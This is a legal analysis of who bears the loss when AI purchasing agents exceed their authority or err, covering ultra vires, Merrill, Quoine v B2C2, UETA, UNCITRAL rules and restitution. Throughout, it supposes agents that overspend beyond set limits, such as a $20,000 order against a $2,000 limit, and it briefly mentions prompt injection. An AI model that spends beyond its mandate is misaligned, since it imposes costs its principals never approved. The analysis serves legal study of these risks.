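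The British rule on insiders could apply to an agent's purchase by accident. Suppose an agent compares twenty shops and buys from one that belongs to a director. If the company's constitution forbids the deal, and it would be valid only because of section 40, section 41 lets the company cancel it. The director must also hand over any gain and cover the company's loss, and cannot plead ignorance, although a connected person who is not a director can. Any director who "authorised the transaction" is liable too. It is unclear whether merely approving the use of an agent that later chooses the shop counts as authorising the transaction.

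D.C. Council's *Code of the District of Columbia* is broader than Delaware's equivalent statute because it lets a corporation challenge its power to act in a suit against an employee or agent, as well as a director or officer. A court can't order software to pay, but this wording might cover a suit against an AI provider if the provider counted as the corporation's agent.

Charities keep more of the old rule, presumably because a donor's money is for a particular purpose. Under section 42 of the British Act, sections 39 and 40 protect an outsider only if it did not know it was dealing with a charity, or if it paid full value and did not know that the act was beyond the constitution or the directors' powers. Suppose a charity's constitution forbids selling property below market value, and its directors tell an agent to sell fifty $300 laptops for $100 each. A dealer who knows the seller is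 a charity gets no protection. But students who then buy the laptops from the dealer at full price, without actual notice of the problem, do not lose them because of it.

### Why public bodies still have strict limits

Shareholders choose to invest in a company and can usually sell their shares if they dislike how it is run, but taxpayers can do neither. The legislature decides how much a public body may spend and on what, and that control would be weak if an official could commit the money by making a mistake. Courts therefore still treat some acts of public bodies as void, as the House of Lords did with English councils' interest rate swaps in 1991.

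The leading American example is the Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Ins Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). In March 1945 the Merrills, who farmed in Idaho, applied to the government-owned corporation to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told the local committee, which acted as the corporation's agent, that they were reseeding 400 of those acres after winter wheat. The committee told them the whole crop was insurable. The application did not mention the reseeding, and the corporation accepted it in May. In July a drought destroyed most of the crop.

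The corporation refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat. It had published them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, seven weeks before the Merrills applied. The Merrills had never seen the exclusion, and apparently neither had the committee. A jury awarded them their loss on all 460 acres, and Idaho's highest court upheld the award because the same facts would have bound a private insurer.

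The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter accepted that the Merrills had reasonably believed they were covered and assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. But he wrote that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent is exceeding his authority, even if the agent does not know the limit. Courts had a duty to respect the conditions Congress set for spending public money. Publication in the Federal Register also counted as legal notice, whether or not anyone read it.

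Justice Jackson, dissenting, called it absurd to assume that every farmer knows what is in the Federal Register. A farmer who read it all, he wrote, "would never get time to plant any crops". Frankfurter had quoted an old saying that people must turn square corners when they deal with the government. Jackson replied that this should not be "a one-way street" and that the government should treat the public with the same care.

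Jackson had the better argument about fairness between the two sides. The corporation wrote the rule and chose the committee, so it could have prevented the mistake far more easily than the Merrills. Frankfurter's argument was about who controls public money, and it holds even if the government was careless. *Merrill* remains good law, and more than 4,000 later decisions cite it.

### When a public agency uses an AI agent

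Suppose the crop insurer replaces its local committees with an AI agent, which tells a farmer that reseeded wheat is insurable and accepts the application. Under *Merrill*, the farmer has no cover for that wheat. The committee's ignorance of the rule did not change the outcome in 1945, so the use of software should not change it either. Air Canada had to compensate a customer for a rather similar mistake by its chatbot, but it paid with its own money, whereas the crop insurer would be paying with public money.

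AI agents could make the hardship much greater. A badly informed committee might mislead the farmers in one county, whereas an agent with the same gap in its knowledge could mislead those across the country in a single season. But an agency can test one agent against its regulations much more cheaply than it can train thousands of committee members. This strengthens Jackson's argument for holding the agency responsible, but the remedy would probably have to come from Congress. A footnote in *Merrill* leaves room for Congress to make an agency liable on the same terms as a private insurer. Congress could, for example, make an agency honor its AI agent's written answers up to a fixed sum per person.

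Suppose a federal office's AI agent orders $20,000 of chairs despite a $2,000 limit. If a published regulation sets the limit, the seller is in the Merrills' position. If the limit is only in the prompt, the seller can point out that *Merrill* was about limits in statutes and regulations, which outsiders can look up. The seller would probably still lose, because American courts generally enforce a federal contract only if the official who made it had actual authority.

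The seller's best hope is ratification. An official with power to spend $50,000 on furniture can approve the chair order. But no official could have approved insurance for the Merrills' reseeded wheat, because the regulation then in force excluded that crop regardless of who accepted the application. So a company selling to a public body should find out who can approve the order, and get that person's approval in writing before it ships anything expensive.

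### A list of acts that AI agents may not perform

A legislature could also set a hard limit for AI agents by listing legal acts that only a person may carry out. Hacker and Holweg's April 2026 working paper, *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, proposes such a list for the European Union. It could cover sales of a company's core assets, changes to its structure, and commitments above a standard value, for example €1 million, depending on the industry. Their main reason is that outsiders can manipulate agents, for instance by prompt injection. With such a list, a company whose agent was manipulated might still end up with goods it didn't want, but it would not lose its core assets.

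German law already has a rule of this kind for people. A business can give an employee a very broad general power to act for it, but Hacker and Holweg note that this power does not include selling the business's land.

Hacker and Holweg describe the listed acts as non-delegable or "presumptively ultra vires". The list would take away the company's power to leave these decisions to software. Strictly speaking, the company would still have capacity, since it could sell its factory if a director signed the contract. The legislature therefore need not copy *Ashbury* and make approval impossible, but it would have to choose between two results.

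If a forbidden deal is void, neither side can enforce it, and both can sign a new contract if they still want one. If it is ineffective until ratified, the company, like the buyer of the memory chips, can wait at no charge to see how the price moves before deciding whether to ratify. On a €1 million order, that could cost the seller far more than in the memory chip example. For the largest deals, it seems better to make the contract void or to allow ratification only within a day or two.

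The value limit also has to be high enough to justify the trouble. Suppose that getting a manager to review and sign an order costs €50 in time and delay, that one order in a thousand is a serious mistake, and that the manager would catch it. The signature is then worthwhile if the average mistake costs more than

€50 × 1,000 = €50,000.

The chair order wasted $10,000, so a signature rule would not be worth its cost for orders like that, but it might well be worth it for a €1 million machine.

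No single figure will suit every case. An agent could avoid a €1 million threshold by splitting a €1.5 million purchase into ten orders of €150,000. Lobstar Wilde's transfer of about $441,000 in tokens was also under €1 million, although it might have counted as a sale of core assets because the agent gave away its entire holding. Anyone can see from a contract whether it is worth more than €1 million or transfers land, but a buyer usually cannot tell whether something is a core asset, because that depends on what else the company owns.

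A seller is even less likely to know whether software made the decision. Suppose a machine maker receives a €1.2 million order from a regular customer and starts work. If the price then falls, the customer can claim that the contract is void because its AI agent placed the order with no human involved. The machine maker has no way to check this, whereas Riche could have looked up what Ashbury was allowed to do.

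A better rule would require a named person to sign any contract on the list. The seller could then ask for the signature before starting work, much as buyers of land already expect a signed document. The signing system would need to confirm that the named person, not the agent, was signing.

### Public registers and readable credentials

Publishing an agent's limits may not protect sellers. Ashbury's memorandum was on a public register and the wheat rule was in the Federal Register, and in both cases publication gave the courts a reason to put the loss on the outsiders, Riche and the Merrills.

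Software weakens Jackson's objection, because a large online shop could automatically check a register for every order. A farmer or a small furniture maker would still have trouble doing so. The legal effect of an entry, or of the lack of one, matters more.

Irish company law offers a good model for registering AI agents. Under the *Companies Act 2014* (Irish Statute Book, 2014), a company's board and any "registered person" count as having authority to exercise any of the company's powers, regardless of limits in its constitution, with some exceptions. Outsiders can therefore rely on the register entry. A register of AI agents could work the same way but also record a limit on each agent's authority. If the chair company registered a limit of $25,000, the $20,000 order would bind it regardless of its agent's prompt. The seller could not enforce the order if the registered limit were $2,000.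 An unregistered limit would not affect a seller who did not know of it.

The registry that Blycha and colleagues propose would also link each AI agent to the documents that define its authority. Other software would check those documents before the agent acted and could block the action. The system would also record any delay between the end of an agent's authority and the time it stopped acting. That record would help a company that withdraws permission on Wednesday and finds that its agent placed an order on Thursday. The fairest rule is probably that the company pays for the order unless the registry already showed the withdrawal.

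A credential sent with the order would save the seller a search. For acts outside the forbidden list, Hacker and Holweg suggest an "authority traffic light". The user picks a standard grade of authority. The agent shows this grade to people as a color and to other software as machine-readable data, similar to the mandates some payment systems already use. Other internal limits would bind a counterparty only if it knew or should have known of them. Standard grades would be easy to understand, but they are too coarse for an instruction such as "office chairs, up to $2,000 including delivery".

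Hacker and Holweg think a traffic light would have helped Air Canada, because its chatbot could have signaled that it had no authority to grant discounts. A promise of a discount would then have been void. But a red light for discounts, like a notice beside the chat window, would not have covered Jake Moffatt's complaint, which was about how the chatbot explained an existing policy.

A seller also has no reason to check a register if it thinks it is dealing with a person. The law could let a company rely on its agent's limits only if the agent identified itself as software or the seller already knew it was. Companies would then have a reason to label their agents. But a label also makes an agent easier to block, and Perplexity refused to give Amazon a label that would have let Amazon block its agent.

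## Mistake and unexpected actions

If a court treats the $20,000 chair order as the company's own act, as it would under the tool theory, the company cannot argue that its agent lacked authority and has to argue that the order was a mistake. Contract law gives limited help when only one party is mistaken, because the other side usually cannot know about the mistake. The company's chances therefore depend mainly on what the seller knew or should have known.

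### One-sided mistakes

The leading decision on mistakes in contracts between computers is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The court applied Singapore law, under which a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other party actually knew it. A party that knows the other has misstated a term cannot treat that term as agreed. A court can infer this knowledge from the circumstances, and a party that deliberately ignores an obvious error counts as knowing.

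Singapore courts can also give relief in equity, a body of rules that English judges developed to soften the results of the common law. A contract is voidable in equity if the other party should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably, for instance by sharp practice. English courts probably do not recognize this ground.

A mistake about a contract's terms is different from a mistaken reason for agreeing to them. In *Smith v Hughes*, a racehorse trainer refused to take oats because they were new and he had wanted old ones. He needed to show that the farmer knew he thought the contract promised old oats, not just that the farmer knew he thought the oats were old. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), a company settled a shipping claim after its employee mistook the date on which a ship had finished unloading. The other side noticed and said nothing, but the settlement was still binding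 because the date was not one of its terms.

The chair company could say it was mistaken about a term, because it thought it was ordering $2,000 worth of chairs. It could instead say it made a wrong assumption about its software, which it expected to respect the limit.

### The trades in Quoine v B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market maker, keeping offers to buy and sell open so that others could trade. One of its programs set these offers using prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program, which then stopped placing new orders to trade bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency. No alert appeared because the alert setting was off.

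By the night of April 19, few orders were left. Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine, and the exchange's software calculated from the remaining prices that they might be unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written software that set prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The software could not run without a price, so he had given it a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. The exchange had sold some 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of one of the two customers, who owned only about 13.5.

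At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine reversed the trades that day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. A risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the statement was not part of the contract. So Quoine had to show that the trades were void or voidable.

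Quoine lost by four judges to one. The trial judge had already refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that doing so would have caused substantial hardship, so B2C2 was left with a claim for damages.

### The programmer's knowledge

The majority held that the two customers had made no mistake about a term. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. Both sides' trading programs had run as programmed.

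This reasoning is bad for the chair company, but the majority described the parties as content to accept what their programs did, at least while this was "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". The company could argue that a $20,000 order was outside those parameters because the limit was $2,000. This argument is stronger if the limit was a setting that the software should have enforced than if it was only a sentence in a prompt.

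The majority then assumed that the customers' mistake was of a relevant kind and considered whether B2C2 had known of it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. If only a person's knowledge at that moment counted, however, anyone who traded by computer would be immune from the law of mistake, as the legal scholars Low and Mik had pointed out. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer, or anyone running the program, knew between programming and the contract. It asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone mistaken would ever pay 10 bitcoin for an ether, and whether he had set out to exploit this.

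The judges found that Boonen had not. The fallback price kept the software running and protected B2C2 if something strange happened in the market. Boonen first set it much higher, then lowered it to 50 and later to 10. He thought that trades at this price were unlikely and had not considered borrowers whose positions the exchange might close automatically. His email did not count against him, because he wrote it after the trades.

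A furniture seller with an ordinary online shop would nearly always win under this test. Whoever programmed the shop surely knew that customers sometimes order too many chairs, but had no reason to think that only a mistaken customer would order $20,000 worth, because some offices want that many. The seller's position is much worse if an employee notices the error before the contract exists and lets the software accept the order anyway.

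### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term, but he would have held the trades voidable in equity. He objected that the majority examined the programmer's state of mind in advance and ignored the circumstances of the actual trades. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. The answer was plain, since Boonen had recognized a breakdown almost as soon as he saw the results.

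He did not think that Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, because the same trades could have happened if a mouse had eaten a cable. He also preferred equity because it lets a court refuse relief that would harm someone else. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin it received from them on other exchanges. B2C2 did not argue against reversal on this basis, but such sales might matter in another case.

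The majority answered that the parties had chosen to trade without a last look at each deal and had not bargained for a right to review the results. Such certainty is valuable to traders who act on a completed trade within seconds. Still, Lord Mance's solution seems better when the price is 250 times too high and someone reports the error within hours. His test would be harder to apply to a price three times the market rate in a fast-moving market.

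It would also be harder to apply to the chair order. If an agent offers $20,000 for a single $200 chair, anyone can see something has gone wrong, but $20,000 worth of chairs at the listed price just looks like a large order. But enforcing the chair order does more harm than enforcing the trades in *Quoine*. Those trades moved bitcoin from one party to another, while enforcing an unwanted chair order leaves the two sides $10,000 worse off in total. If the seller learns of the error before shipping, there is a strong reason to let the company cancel.

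### Whose knowledge counts with a language model

The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The trial judge had predicted that the law would develop further, particularly for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

If a human clerk accepts the chair order, a court can ask what the clerk knew. Suppose instead that the furniture shop uses a language model to negotiate with customers' agents and accept their orders. The company's agent mentions a $2,000 budget, then orders $20,000 worth of chairs. The shop's model accepts, and no employee reads the exchange until the chairs have shipped.

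The engineers who developed the model are the nearest equivalent to Boonen, but they know nothing about the shop. Boonen chose the price that caused the trouble, whereas nobody at the developer chose how the model would respond to an order for ten times the stated budget. That response came from the model's training, the shop's instructions and the conversation. Developers can make a model's answers mostly deterministic, but still no one will have decided in advance what it should do with this order.

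Looking at what the shop's own staff knew makes more sense, and the majority's test already includes the person running the program. The test also requires knowledge only of the type of mistake, not of the particular one. If the shop told its model never to question a quantity, or kept using it after several complaints about oversized orders, a court could find that the shop knew of such errors and meant to profit from them. If the shop gave its model neutral instructions and never checked the results, the sale would probably stand.

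The model's log could change this if it contained a note such as "ten times the stated budget, probably an error". A note that any employee could have read is good evidence of what the shop should have known, even though software does not know things in the legal sense and a model's explanation of its own behavior can be wrong. The same note written by a clerk on an order form would count against the shop, and replacing the clerk with software should not improve the shop's position.

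This does not conflict with the view that an agent's data should not count as the user's knowledge for ratification. If the data did count, the user would lose the right to refuse a purchase that no person had considered, whereas here the shop would lose only the benefit of someone else's error.

In Singapore, the company would also have to show that the shop acted unconscionably. For Lord Mance, it would be enough that the shop insisted on keeping the deal after recognizing the error. His approach suits language models better, because a court can ask what a reasonable trader would have realized without first deciding whose state of mind the software's output represents.

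### Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law

Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting deals directly with unexpected actions by software. It is optional because the drafters generally thought existing law was sufficient and worried that a special rule could interfere with it. A party that uses an automated system normally bears the risk of what the system does. But under article 8, the other party may not rely on the system's action if both of these conditions hold:

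1. The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

The article covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and software that works as designed but produces a surprising result. It could therefore apply to an order caused by hidden text on a web page. The parties can agree to exclude the article, and a seller might well try to do so in its standard terms.

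Article 8 does not make a contract void, because only the other party loses the right to rely on the action. The chair company could still demand delivery if it decided it wanted the chairs. Nor does the article make the contract voidable in the usual sense, because the company does not have to cancel anything or act by a deadline. If the seller sues for the price, the company can answer that the seller may not rely on the order. The article can also apply to one action within a valid contract. If a company's software unexpectedly sends a notice ending a supply agreement, the supplier may be unable to rely on the notice, in which case the agreement continues.

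Article 8 has no rule on returning goods or money, so a court would have to find one in national law. It also gives the seller no way to demand a decision, so a company whose agent ordered too many memory chips could wait to see whether their price rose, as it could under the rules on ratification. But the seller has less reason to complain here, because article 8 applies only if the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong.

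Whether the company could reasonably have expected a $20,000 order depends partly on what people know about such software. A company that knows how often shopping agents overspent in the experiment Gilbert + Tobin describes cannot call a $2,300 order very surprising. It could say that of a $20,000 order, which is ten times the limit, unless the provider had warned of this fault or it had happened before.

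The company would then have to show that the seller knew or should have known that the company did not expect the order. The table assumes that the company could not have expected it.

| What happened at the seller | Majority in *Quoine* | Lord Mance | Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order looked normal | The contract stands | The contract stands | The seller may rely on the order |
| Software accepted it, but anyone reading the messages would have seen the error | The contract probably stands | The company can probably cancel | The seller probably may not rely on the order |
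| An employee saw the error and let the order through | Void if the mistake concerns a term, otherwise unsettled | Void or voidable | The seller may not rely on the order |

Neither article 8 nor the guide to it specifies when the seller must have had this knowledge. If the seller's software accepts the order at night and an employee recognizes the error in the morning, before the chairs ship, a court could reasonably hold that the seller may no longer rely on the order. That would give the seller a reason to check large orders while they are still cheap to cancel.

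### Section 10 of UETA

Under section 10 of UETA, the American model law on electronic transactions, a person can sometimes escape a mistaken order even if the other side had no reason to suspect an error. According to the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, this narrow right, in section 10(2), applies when an individual makes a mistake while using someone else's electronic agent and that agent provided no way to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have used it or benefited from it. A typical example is a shopper who enters 10 instead of 1 on a website that has no confirmation page.

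Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read the section more broadly. One of their examples is a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They argue that section 10(2) lets customers reverse such transactions if the agent gave them no means of preventing or correcting the error. They add that the provider cannot remove this right in its terms, because the parties may not vary section 10(2) by agreement.

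The wording does not support their reading. The customer asked for one mug and so made no error. Software acting for the customer made the error, whereas the section is about errors in dealing with someone else's software. The mug shop's checkout is someone else's software, but if it displayed "100 mugs" and asked for confirmation, it probably provided the required opportunity, even though only the customer's agent was there to use it.

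UETA's official comments limit section 10(2) to human error. They call an error by an electronic agent a "system error" and leave it to the section's other rules and the general law of mistake. This rules out an argument for the broad reading based on the tool theory. The comments do treat an electronic agent's actions as those of the person who uses it, but even if that makes the purchase of 100 mugs the customer's act, it doesn't make the agent's error a human error under section 10(2).

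The argument is stronger if the customer typed 100 by mistake and the shopping agent placed the order without asking for confirmation. Because the provider runs the agent, the customer may have been dealing with another person's electronic agent. But section 10 covers errors in a transmission "between parties to a transaction", and the mug shop took no part in the exchange between the customer and the provider. The section is also partly meant to encourage businesses that use electronic agents to add confirmation pages, and the shop cannot add one to another company's software. If the shop itself offers the shopping agent, neither objection applies and the customer should be able to cancel.

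Stern and Greenwood's practical advice is sound even if their reading of the section is wrong. They want providers to let users review and correct a purchase before it becomes final. This prevents errors, and a user who had a real chance to object but did not has arguably approved the purchase.

Section 10(1) may be more useful to companies, because it is not limited to individuals or to human errors. If the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors, a party that followed it can avoid the effect of an error that the other party would have detected by following it too. Suppose the chair company agrees to attach a signed mandate to each order, and a regular supplier agrees to check the order against it. The company's system attaches a mandate for $2,000, but the supplier skips the check and accepts an order for $20,000. The company would have a good claim to avoid the order.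 The supplier might object that the order arrived exactly as the agent sent it, but under the official comments, a buyer who types 1,000 instead of 100 has also made an error.

Section 10 leaves other errors to the parties' contract and the general law, including the law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood summarize the main American rule, § 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. The mistake must concern a basic assumption and have a material and harmful effect on the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of it. Either the other side must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. This rule is more generous than the Singapore common law rule because a mistaken assumption can be enough.

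In their example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who has a conference in Paris, Texas. If the agent's note to the French hotel mentions the conference in Texas, the hotel might have reason to know of the mistake. But they ask whether the faults of AI agents are so well known that customers bear the risk just by using them. If courts said yes, the customer would have no remedy under this rule, even against a hotel that had noticed the error. A fairer rule would make users bear the risk only of errors that the other side has no reason to notice.

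### Article 14 of the Electronic Communications Convention

UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007) contains a similar rule for contracts between businesses in different countries. By July 2024, the Convention was in force in 18 countries. Article 14 applies when a natural person makes an input error in a message to another party's automated system and the system gives no opportunity to correct it. The person can withdraw the part containing the error if they give notice as soon as possible and have not received any material benefit from the goods or services.

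| | UETA section 10(2) | Convention article 14 | Model law article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | An individual made an error | A natural person made an input error | An automated system did something unexpected |
| Who can use the rule | The individual | That person or the party they were acting for | The party that used the system |
| Must the other side have had reason to know? | No | No | Yes |
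| Effect | The individual can avoid the effect of the record | The sender can withdraw the part with the error | The other side may not rely on the action |
| Can the parties exclude it? | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a purchasing clerk orders ten desks and ten chairs on a foreign supplier's website but mistypes the number of chairs as 100. If the site gave no chance to correct the number, article 14 of the Convention lets the clerk's employer withdraw the order for chairs and keep the order for desks. UETA does not expressly extend its own right to employers. Consumers, however, cannot use article 14, because the Convention excludes purchases for personal, family or household purposes.

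A seller's knowledge matters under article 8 but not under the rules on human error, and there is a good reason for the difference. A seller can prevent many typing errors by adding a confirmation page, but that page will not stop a customer's AI agent that has misunderstood its instructions from confirming the order.

Article 14 does not cover an AI agent's errors, because an agent is not a natural person. It may not cover a person's error in instructing an agent either. If the clerk types $20,000 instead of $2,000 when instructing the company's own agent, the error is in a message to that agent, not to the supplier's system. Article 8 is unlikely to help, because the company could reasonably have expected its agent to spend what the clerk had typed. The company would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, and it would be wise to contact the supplier before the chairs ship.

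## What can be reversed in practice

If a court agrees that the $20,000 chair order does not bind the company, the company still has to get its money back and the seller its chairs. Courts try to return both sides to where they stood before the order, which lawyers call unwinding. This works quite well for money, less well for goods, and hardly at all for information that has been deleted or disclosed.

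### Restitution after a void contract

If a contract is void, or the user refuses to ratify it, neither side has a legal basis for keeping what it received, and restitution requires each to give it back. The seller returns the price, and the company returns the chairs or pays their value.

The seller cannot claim damages, because it has no contract with the company. So the seller can recover the chairs through restitution, but not the $5,000 profit it expected.

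### Rescission and its four limits

If the contract is voidable, for example because the seller lied about the chairs, the company has to cancel it first. This is rescission. According to Hall Ellis' *Rescission of Contract*, it treats the contract as if it had never existed, and it can be available even after both sides have fully performed. Under English law, a party can lose the right to rescind in four main ways:

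1. It affirms the contract, for instance by deciding to keep the chairs after discovering the lie.
2. The two sides can no longer substantially return what they received.
3. It waits too long.
4. Someone else has acquired rights in the goods, in good faith and for value.

The second and third limits are less strict than they sound. In 2007, a Mr Salt paid £21,895 for a Cadillac that the dealer, Stratstone, had wrongly described as brand new, according to The In-House Lawyer's *The Court of Appeal clarifies the law on remedies for misrepresentation*. He first won only £3,000 in damages, but a judge later ordered the dealer to take back the car and refund the price. The Court of Appeal upheld this order in 2015. Gowling WLG explains that neither the car's loss of value nor Mr Salt's occasional use of it prevented rescission, because the court could still do "practical justice".

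The ruling also casts doubt on *Leaf v International Galleries*, a 1950 case under which a buyer's time to rescind for an innocent false statement could start running on the day of the contract, even if the buyer had not yet discovered the statement was false. This matters for purchases by AI agents because a user may not learn for months what the agent bought or what the seller told it.

Salt's case helps a deceived buyer more than a buyer whose agent made a mistake. The dealer had to bear the loss in value because it had made the false statement. A furniture seller that did nothing wrong has a much stronger claim to payment for scratches and wear.

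The fourth limit protects people who had no part in the original deal, and American courts apply it too. Alexi's *Can rescission be rescinded where the rights of third parties are prejudiced?* quotes a 1962 California decision that rules out rescission where it would prejudice third parties' rights. The party that wanted to cancel must then seek another remedy, such as damages.

### Recipients who have already spent the money

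Someone facing a claim for restitution may have a defense called change of position. Lord Goff described it in *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991), a case about a law firm partner who gambled with money taken from the firm. In a passage quoted in *Philip Collins Ltd v Davis*, he said the defense covers a person whose circumstances have changed so much that full repayment would be unfair. He added that merely having spent the money is not enough, because the person might have spent the same amount anyway.

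Suppose a company's agent pays a freelance designer $20,000 for a $2,000 invoice. She reasonably takes the extra $18,000 for a bonus and spends $6,000 of it on a trip she would not otherwise have taken. When the company asks for its money back, she should have to repay $12,000. If she had spent the $6,000 on rent, she would owe the full $18,000, since she had to pay it anyway. She would also owe the full $18,000 if she had known about the mistake when she booked the trip.

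In *South Tyneside Metropolitan BC v Svenska International plc* (1995), the court held that the change of position defense normally covers only changes that happen after the money arrives, though it left room for exceptions. A furniture shop that rents extra storage because it expects payment for a large order may therefore be unable to use the defense if it signs the lease before the payment arrives.

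### The English swaps cases

The best evidence of what happens when a court declares many completed deals void comes from British local government. In the 1980s, about 130 local authorities made interest rate swaps and similar contracts with about 80 banks. In a simple swap, the two sides agree on a notional sum, which neither pays, and then pay each other interest on it, usually one at a fixed rate and the other at a market rate. A council that pays the market rate gains if rates fall and loses if they rise.

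In March 1989, the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham had borrowings of £390 million, but its swaps covered notional sums of more than £6 billion. Its auditor challenged the swaps in court, and the council itself argued against them. The Court of Appeal thought that some of the later swaps might be lawful as a way to manage the council's debts. In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991), the House of Lords held that all the swaps were beyond the council's powers, because a council can do only what Parliament has expressly or impliedly authorized.

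The decision left hundreds of other swaps to unwind. Nine months later, 203 lawsuits were still open and 18 had been settled, according to the High Court's ruling on legal costs in *Re Interest Rate Swap Litigation* (1991). Banks had brought most of them, but councils had brought ten because they had paid out more than they had received. The court selected a few lead cases and put the others on hold.

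Two estimates from the British Bankers' Association, cited in the same ruling, show how little restitution can be worth to a party with a good bargain. Replacing the lost swaps would cost the banks between £500 million and £560 million. If everyone returned every payment, the banks would receive a net total of about £125 million, at most a quarter of the replacement cost. Restitution covers only the payments already made, and the banks had also lost the payments they expected over the remaining years.

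One of the lead disputes became the House of Lords' *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996). On June 18, 1987, Westdeutsche, a German bank, paid Islington council £2.5 million up front under a swap. In return, the bank would pay a lower rate of interest later. This worked much like a loan, and councils liked such deals because they avoided the legal controls on borrowing. By June 1989, Islington had made four payments to the bank, totaling £1,354,474.07. The bank was therefore still short by

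£2,500,000.00 − £1,354,474.07 = £1,145,525.93.

English courts traditionally let people who had not received what they paid for recover their money only if they had received nothing at all, and the bank had received over a million pounds. But its lawyers found a forgotten line of cases about void annuities, in which courts had added up the payments in each direction and ordered the side that had received more to pay the difference. The trial judge did the same. By the time the case reached the House of Lords, Islington no longer disputed that it owed the balance.

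The parties still disagreed about interest. The lower courts had awarded compound interest, which is charged on earlier interest as well as on the debt. The House of Lords, by three votes to two, allowed only simple interest, running from the day of the £2.5 million payment. Ten years' interest at 8% on a £1 million debt is £800,000 if simple and about £1.16 million if compounded yearly.

Lord Goff and Lord Woolf, in the minority, thought that simple interest left the council with part of its gain. They were right about the economics, because a bank that lends money commercially earns compound interest on it. The majority replied that Parliament had twice chosen to authorize only simple interest for such claims, and that the bank had not argued the point on which the minority relied. The House of Lords allowed compound interest in a tax case in 2007, but the UK Supreme Court later departed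 from that decision.

As Lord Goff remarked, the swaps were easy to reverse because they involved only money. Even so, it took more than five years after *Hazell* to settle the interest on one of them. If a new law made every large order by an AI agent void unless a person had signed it, and one popular agent placed 10,000 unsigned orders of that size before anyone noticed, the parties would have to work out who owed what on all 10,000. Many of those deals would have suited both sides, so a rule that lets users ratify the good ones would produce far fewer lawsuits. Any list of void acts for AI agents should therefore be short.

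### Unwinding the chair order at four points

Suppose the company paid the $20,000 in advance and has a right to undo the order. The chairs cost the seller $15,000. The value of that right depends on what has happened since the agent placed the order.

| When the company objects | What has to go back | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Before shipping | $20,000 | Almost none, unless the seller made the chairs specially |
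| After delivery | $20,000 and the chairs | $3,000 for transport, plus any wear |
| After the company has resold the chairs | $20,000 and the value of the chairs | Putting a figure on that value |
| After a payment in cryptocurrency has moved on | The value of the payment, or the tokens themselves | Finding someone who can pay |

If the chairs have not shipped, the seller refunds the money and keeps the chairs for its next customer. If the seller has already covered them in fabric with the company's logo, they may be worth much less than $15,000 to anyone else. The seller could then argue that it changed its position because of the payment and should not have to refund all of it.

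After delivery, both sides can still return what they received, but somebody has to pay $3,000 for the truck. If the company has used the chairs for a month and the seller can now resell them for only $12,000, returning everything leaves the seller $3,000 worse off, or $6,000 if it also pays for the truck. A court should make the company pay for at least the wear. The company might prefer to keep a few chairs, but then the parties would have to agree on a price for them.

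A purchase is harder to reverse once the goods have been resold. A manager who resold the chairs knowing what had happened would probably have ratified the purchase, which leaves nothing to reverse. Suppose instead that the company's warehouse software listed the chairs as surplus and sold them to a start-up for $12,000 before any person noticed. If the original sale was void, the seller may still own the chairs and be able to claim them from the start-up, whereas the start-up normally keeps them if the sale was voidable.

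If the start-up keeps the chairs, the company has to pay the seller for their value, which could be $12,000 or $20,000. At $12,000, the seller refunds a net $8,000 and keeps $12,000 for chairs that cost it $15,000. At $20,000, the seller refunds nothing, and the company loses $8,000 on an order it never approved. The company has a good argument for the lower figure because it sold the chairs innocently and has no more than $12,000 left from them, but the seller will reply that it did not choose the start-up or the price.

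Paying in cryptocurrency does not by itself make a refund harder. If the agent paid an honest shop $20,000 in tokens and the shop used them to pay its manufacturer, the shop still owes the company $20,000. The company does not need those particular tokens back, and the shop would have had to pay its manufacturer anyway.

If the shop was fake, the company would much rather follow the tokens than pursue the fraudster. In *Westdeutsche*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson wrote that someone who obtains property by fraud holds it on trust for the victim, who can trace it into other hands. The public ledger may show where the tokens went, but only a person with the private key, a secret code that controls the wallet, can move them. A court cannot order an unknown person to hand over the key. If the tokens have reached an exchange that checks its customers' identities, a court can order the exchange to freeze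 them. If an innocent buyer has paid for them, the company will probably have to pursue the fraudster instead.

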